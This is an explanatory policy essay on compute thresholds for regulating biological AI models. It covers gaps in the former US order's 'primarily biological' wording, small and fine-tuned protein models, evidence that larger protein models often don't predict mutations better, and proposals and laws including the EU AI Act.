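The biological threshold could miss models that deserved attention or catch models that didn't. The 2024 study focused on a gap in the order's wording that let some models through. Later research found that larger protein models are often no better than medium-sized ones, which is a harder problem for the threshold.

### Models trained on text as well as sequences

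If "primarily biological sequence data" means more than half, a model with a smaller share fell under the general threshold of 10^26 operations instead of the biological one. Epoch AI illustrated this gap with a model trained using 10^25 operations, which would typically be trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Even if a developer included all 1.4 trillion protein tokens in the main public databases, protein would make up only 14% of the training data.

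Each token takes about the same number of operations whatever it represents, so protein would also account for about 14% of the compute:

0.14 × 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^24 operations

That is 14 times the biological threshold and more than EvolutionaryScale used to train ESM3, but the developer would have had nothing to report.

Epoch AI thought that mixed-data models might match or outperform smaller, purely biological ones, but it presented no test of this. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, describes how a language model that covers many languages does worse in each than a single-language model of the same size. Training one model on proteins, text and code might similarly make it worse at proteins, which is some reason to doubt Epoch AI's view.

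The study's real example was Galactica-120B, whose training data included the sequence databases UniProt and RefSeq. Galactica shows that developers do mix biological data with other data, but it's a weak example of a dangerous model that the threshold misses. The operations used on biological data were a minority of the total and may well have numbered fewer than 10^23. In that case, a purely biological model trained on the same sequences wouldn't have reached the threshold either.

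By 2026, frontier language models were the obvious models for a compute threshold to catch. Epoch AI's 2026 figures imply about 10^26 operations for a frontier training run. The general threshold would therefore have begun to cover the largest models, leaving the gap to models trained with somewhat less compute. Developers rarely publish how much sequence data they use, so outsiders can't tell which models fall into the gap.

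One remedy would be to drop "primarily" and count only the operations spent on biological data. The model in Epoch AI's example would then be well over the threshold. Developers know what they train on, so they could easily do the calculation, but a regulator would have trouble checking it.

This rule would also catch many general-purpose models. In a run of 10^25 operations, biological data would need to make up only 1% of the tokens to reach 10^23, and in a run of 10^26 only 0.1%. A company that added a few protein databases to its scientific data might have to report on a model that does nothing useful with them. Regulators would also have to decide whether a protein structure, or a journal article that quotes a sequence, counts as biological sequence data.

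### Small, adapted and foreign models

Better wording would not help a compute threshold catch small models. Moulange and colleagues argued in 2023 that compute rules suit frontier language models because training one takes hundreds or thousands of advanced chips, which few companies have. Biological design tools take far less compute to train. A threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold, their example, would also cover ordinary academic projects worldwide, and a regulator would struggle even to identify who was running them.

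Many developers don't train a model from scratch. In Epoch AI's 2026 database, 253 of the 1,196 models are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and 58 of those build on ESM-2. Fine-tuning adds little compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of the original training run for general-purpose models, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Adding 14% to the published estimates for ESM2-15B would still leave them below 10^23 operations.

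Fine-tuning and other improvements after training can increase a model's ability by much more than the extra compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that, for general-purpose models, these improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute. It is unknown whether this holds for protein models. If it does, an improved ESM2-15B could perform like a model trained with at least 2.5 × 10^23 operations.

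Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, found that 18 of the 20 models with the most training compute on Epoch AI's list had at least one author who worked in the US, so a US rule was a reasonable place to start. The threshold's reach abroad was a problem mainly because of one model, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM-100B.

It's less clear that the models over the threshold needed watching. Hooker didn't see a decidedly different risk in them than in earlier generations. Bloomfield and colleagues, who want regulation, also expected their proposed tests to show no substantial risk from the biological models of 2024. This matters less if the threshold was only meant as an early warning.

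The threshold applied to the largest version of ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters and which users reached through EvolutionaryScale's servers. It did not apply to the 1.4-billion-parameter version that anyone could download and modify. Even training the small version on as many tokens as the large one would have taken only about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold.

Most developers below the threshold document no precautions. Epoch AI found safeguards for 3.2% of all the models in its 2026 database. The figure was 95% for frontier language models and 1.4%, or about 16 models, for all the others. Developers had documented a risk assessment for 2.5% of all models. Many of the models without safeguards probably need none, and Epoch AI did not judge whether the existing safeguards work. Evo 2, which is far above the threshold, is among the few biological models whose developers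 reported both a risk assessment and tests for dangerous abilities. A reporting rule aimed at the largest models may collect much of its information from the developers who already publish the most.

### Does more compute make a better biological model?

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. One comparison gives some evidence that they do. xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained with roughly 8 to 12 times as much compute as ESM2-15B, beat it on most benchmark tasks, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. But the two models also differ in design, data and training objective, so compute may not fully explain the better results.

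ESM3 offers a cleaner comparison because EvolutionaryScale trained the same kind of model at several sizes. The company tested each one on designing proteins in which certain amino acids, far apart in the chain, sit close together at specified positions. Success rose with size from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters, and the larger models' advantage became clearer after further training on examples of good and bad designs.

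The ProGen3 paper, *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, also argues for larger models, but the benefit may be narrower than the title suggests. According to *protein lms* (2026), a review of the field, larger ProGen3 models generate a wider variety of proteins, but cells are only slightly better at producing these than the proteins from smaller models.

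Results on tests of mutations are very different. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares six ESM2 models on 154 laboratory experiments from ProteinGym. The version with 650 million parameters did better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. *protein lms* reports a similar finding by Pascal Notin across several families of models, in which performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion. Evo 2, the model with the most known training compute, is near the bottom of the ProteinGym leaderboard, although protein mutations are a hard test for a model trained on DNA.

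Small models can also do well with very little compute. *No Generation without Representation* (Eris, 2026) describes a protein model with 309 million parameters, trained on 33 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. On ProteinGym, the model was competitive with others trained with 50 to 200 times as much compute.

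Part of the trouble with large models comes from how researchers get predictions from them. Researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the original amino acid and to the mutation. Very large models put nearly all the probability on the original, so almost every mutation looks harmful, while very small models give all amino acids similar probabilities, so every mutation looks harmless.

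Hou and colleagues show this with PTEN, a well-studied human protein. The ESM2 version with 150 million parameters ranked PTEN's mutations best, with a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and measured effects on cell growth (1 would be a perfect ranking). The smallest and largest versions both scored below 0.3. But all six sizes did about equally well on proteins where the models' confidence was moderate. The largest model may therefore contain as much useful information as the medium-sized ones, and a better method might extract it.

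The largest models have little advantage on other tests either. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* found that larger models weren't systematically better at predicting the properties of antibodies, apart from marginal gains on two properties. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* found that medium-sized models do well when researchers adapt them to new tasks.

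More data doesn't reliably improve predictions of mutation effects either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models of the same design, each trained on the protein sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Performance fluctuated, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database grew by a billion sequences. In the best year, the average correlation with laboratory results was 0.38.

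Laboratory measurements made a much bigger difference. When Spinner and colleagues used 10% of the measurements for each protein to train a simple predictor on top of the model, the correlation rose to 0.52. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because different mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and test data. A stricter test used four experiments on one bacterial enzyme. A model trained on a single earlier experiment predicted the later ones about as well as a model trained on around a decade of collected sequences.

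The value of compute depends on the task. It seems to help with designing proteins to a specification, and Hou and colleagues accept that it has helped with predicting structure. But it does little for predicting mutations once models exceed about a billion parameters. Epoch AI's 2026 report suggests that compute might matter even less for abilities that someone could misuse.

### Compute, data or capability

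Heim and Koessler make the best case for keeping a threshold anyway. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, but regulators can't test a model's abilities until it exists. They would therefore use compute only to decide which developers have to notify the government and examine their models, and base decisions about safeguards on later tests.

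Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold works in biology. They say it depends on whether ability rises predictably with compute and whether the rule affects few enough developers to be practical. Only three known biological models exceed 10^23 operations, so a threshold set there would affect few developers. It is less clear that ability rises predictably with compute. They think a threshold might suit broad models such as ESM3 better than specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which fits the evidence from protein design.

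Hooker thinks any fixed number will fail because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. She would have regulators examine roughly the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked within their own field on an index in which compute is only one measure. That share of all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database would be 60 to 120 models instead of a handful. The cutoff would adjust as the field changed. But regulators would need figures on every model to rank them, and they would examine the same share even if no model was dangerous. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether their model would be examined.

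Bloomfield and colleagues, several of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, propose requiring review before release for two kinds of models. The first kind is trained with a very large amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data. The second is trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new data on viruses with pandemic potential.

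The compute route would cover no known purely biological model. Because it omits the word "primarily", it would cover a large enough model trained on mixed data, but Epoch AI's example at 10^25 would be too small. Coverage would therefore depend mostly on the data route, which could reach small and fine-tuned models. Spinner and colleagues' results support the idea that a modest amount of the right data can matter more than a huge training run. The data route would be difficult to apply, since officials would have to define "especially sensitive" and find out who holds such data.

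Testing what models can do would come closest to measuring their risk. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing models before release, starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They prefer this to checking models against a list of known pathogens, because such a list would miss new threats. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues for matching developers' duties to their models' abilities. Such tests were scarce when Pannu and colleagues wrote, and they knew of no published outside biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

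A regulator that relied on testing would still have to choose which of a thousand models to test. It could use compute to identify a few large ones with little effort, and a sensitive-data rule to pick out small ones. The proposals are therefore easier to combine than the dispute over thresholds suggests. Moulange and colleagues would add controls outside the model, including checks on customers and screening of synthetic DNA orders, which apply whatever the model's size.

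### What the law covers now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that these duties cover biological risks, but finds that developers have so much discretion over their tests that the results are hard to compare.

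The EU threshold misses almost the opposite kind of model from the American one. The table shows which models each compute threshold would cover, ignoring where the developer is based and whether a model counts as general-purpose.

| Model | US order: 10^23, primarily biological | 10^23 spent on biological data | EU presumption: over 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | no | no | no |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | yes | yes | no |
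| ESM3 (largest) | yes | yes | no |
| Evo 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Mixed-data model just over 10^25, 14% protein | no | yes | yes |

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, based on criteria such as its size, training data and number of users. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue that ESM3 should qualify, although its training compute was only about a tenth of the threshold. Even then, according to Pannu and colleagues, the Act excludes models used only for scientific research.

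California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers foundation models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. Current protein models use less compute and narrower data, so the act does not cover them. The United States has had no federal compute threshold for biological models since Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release.
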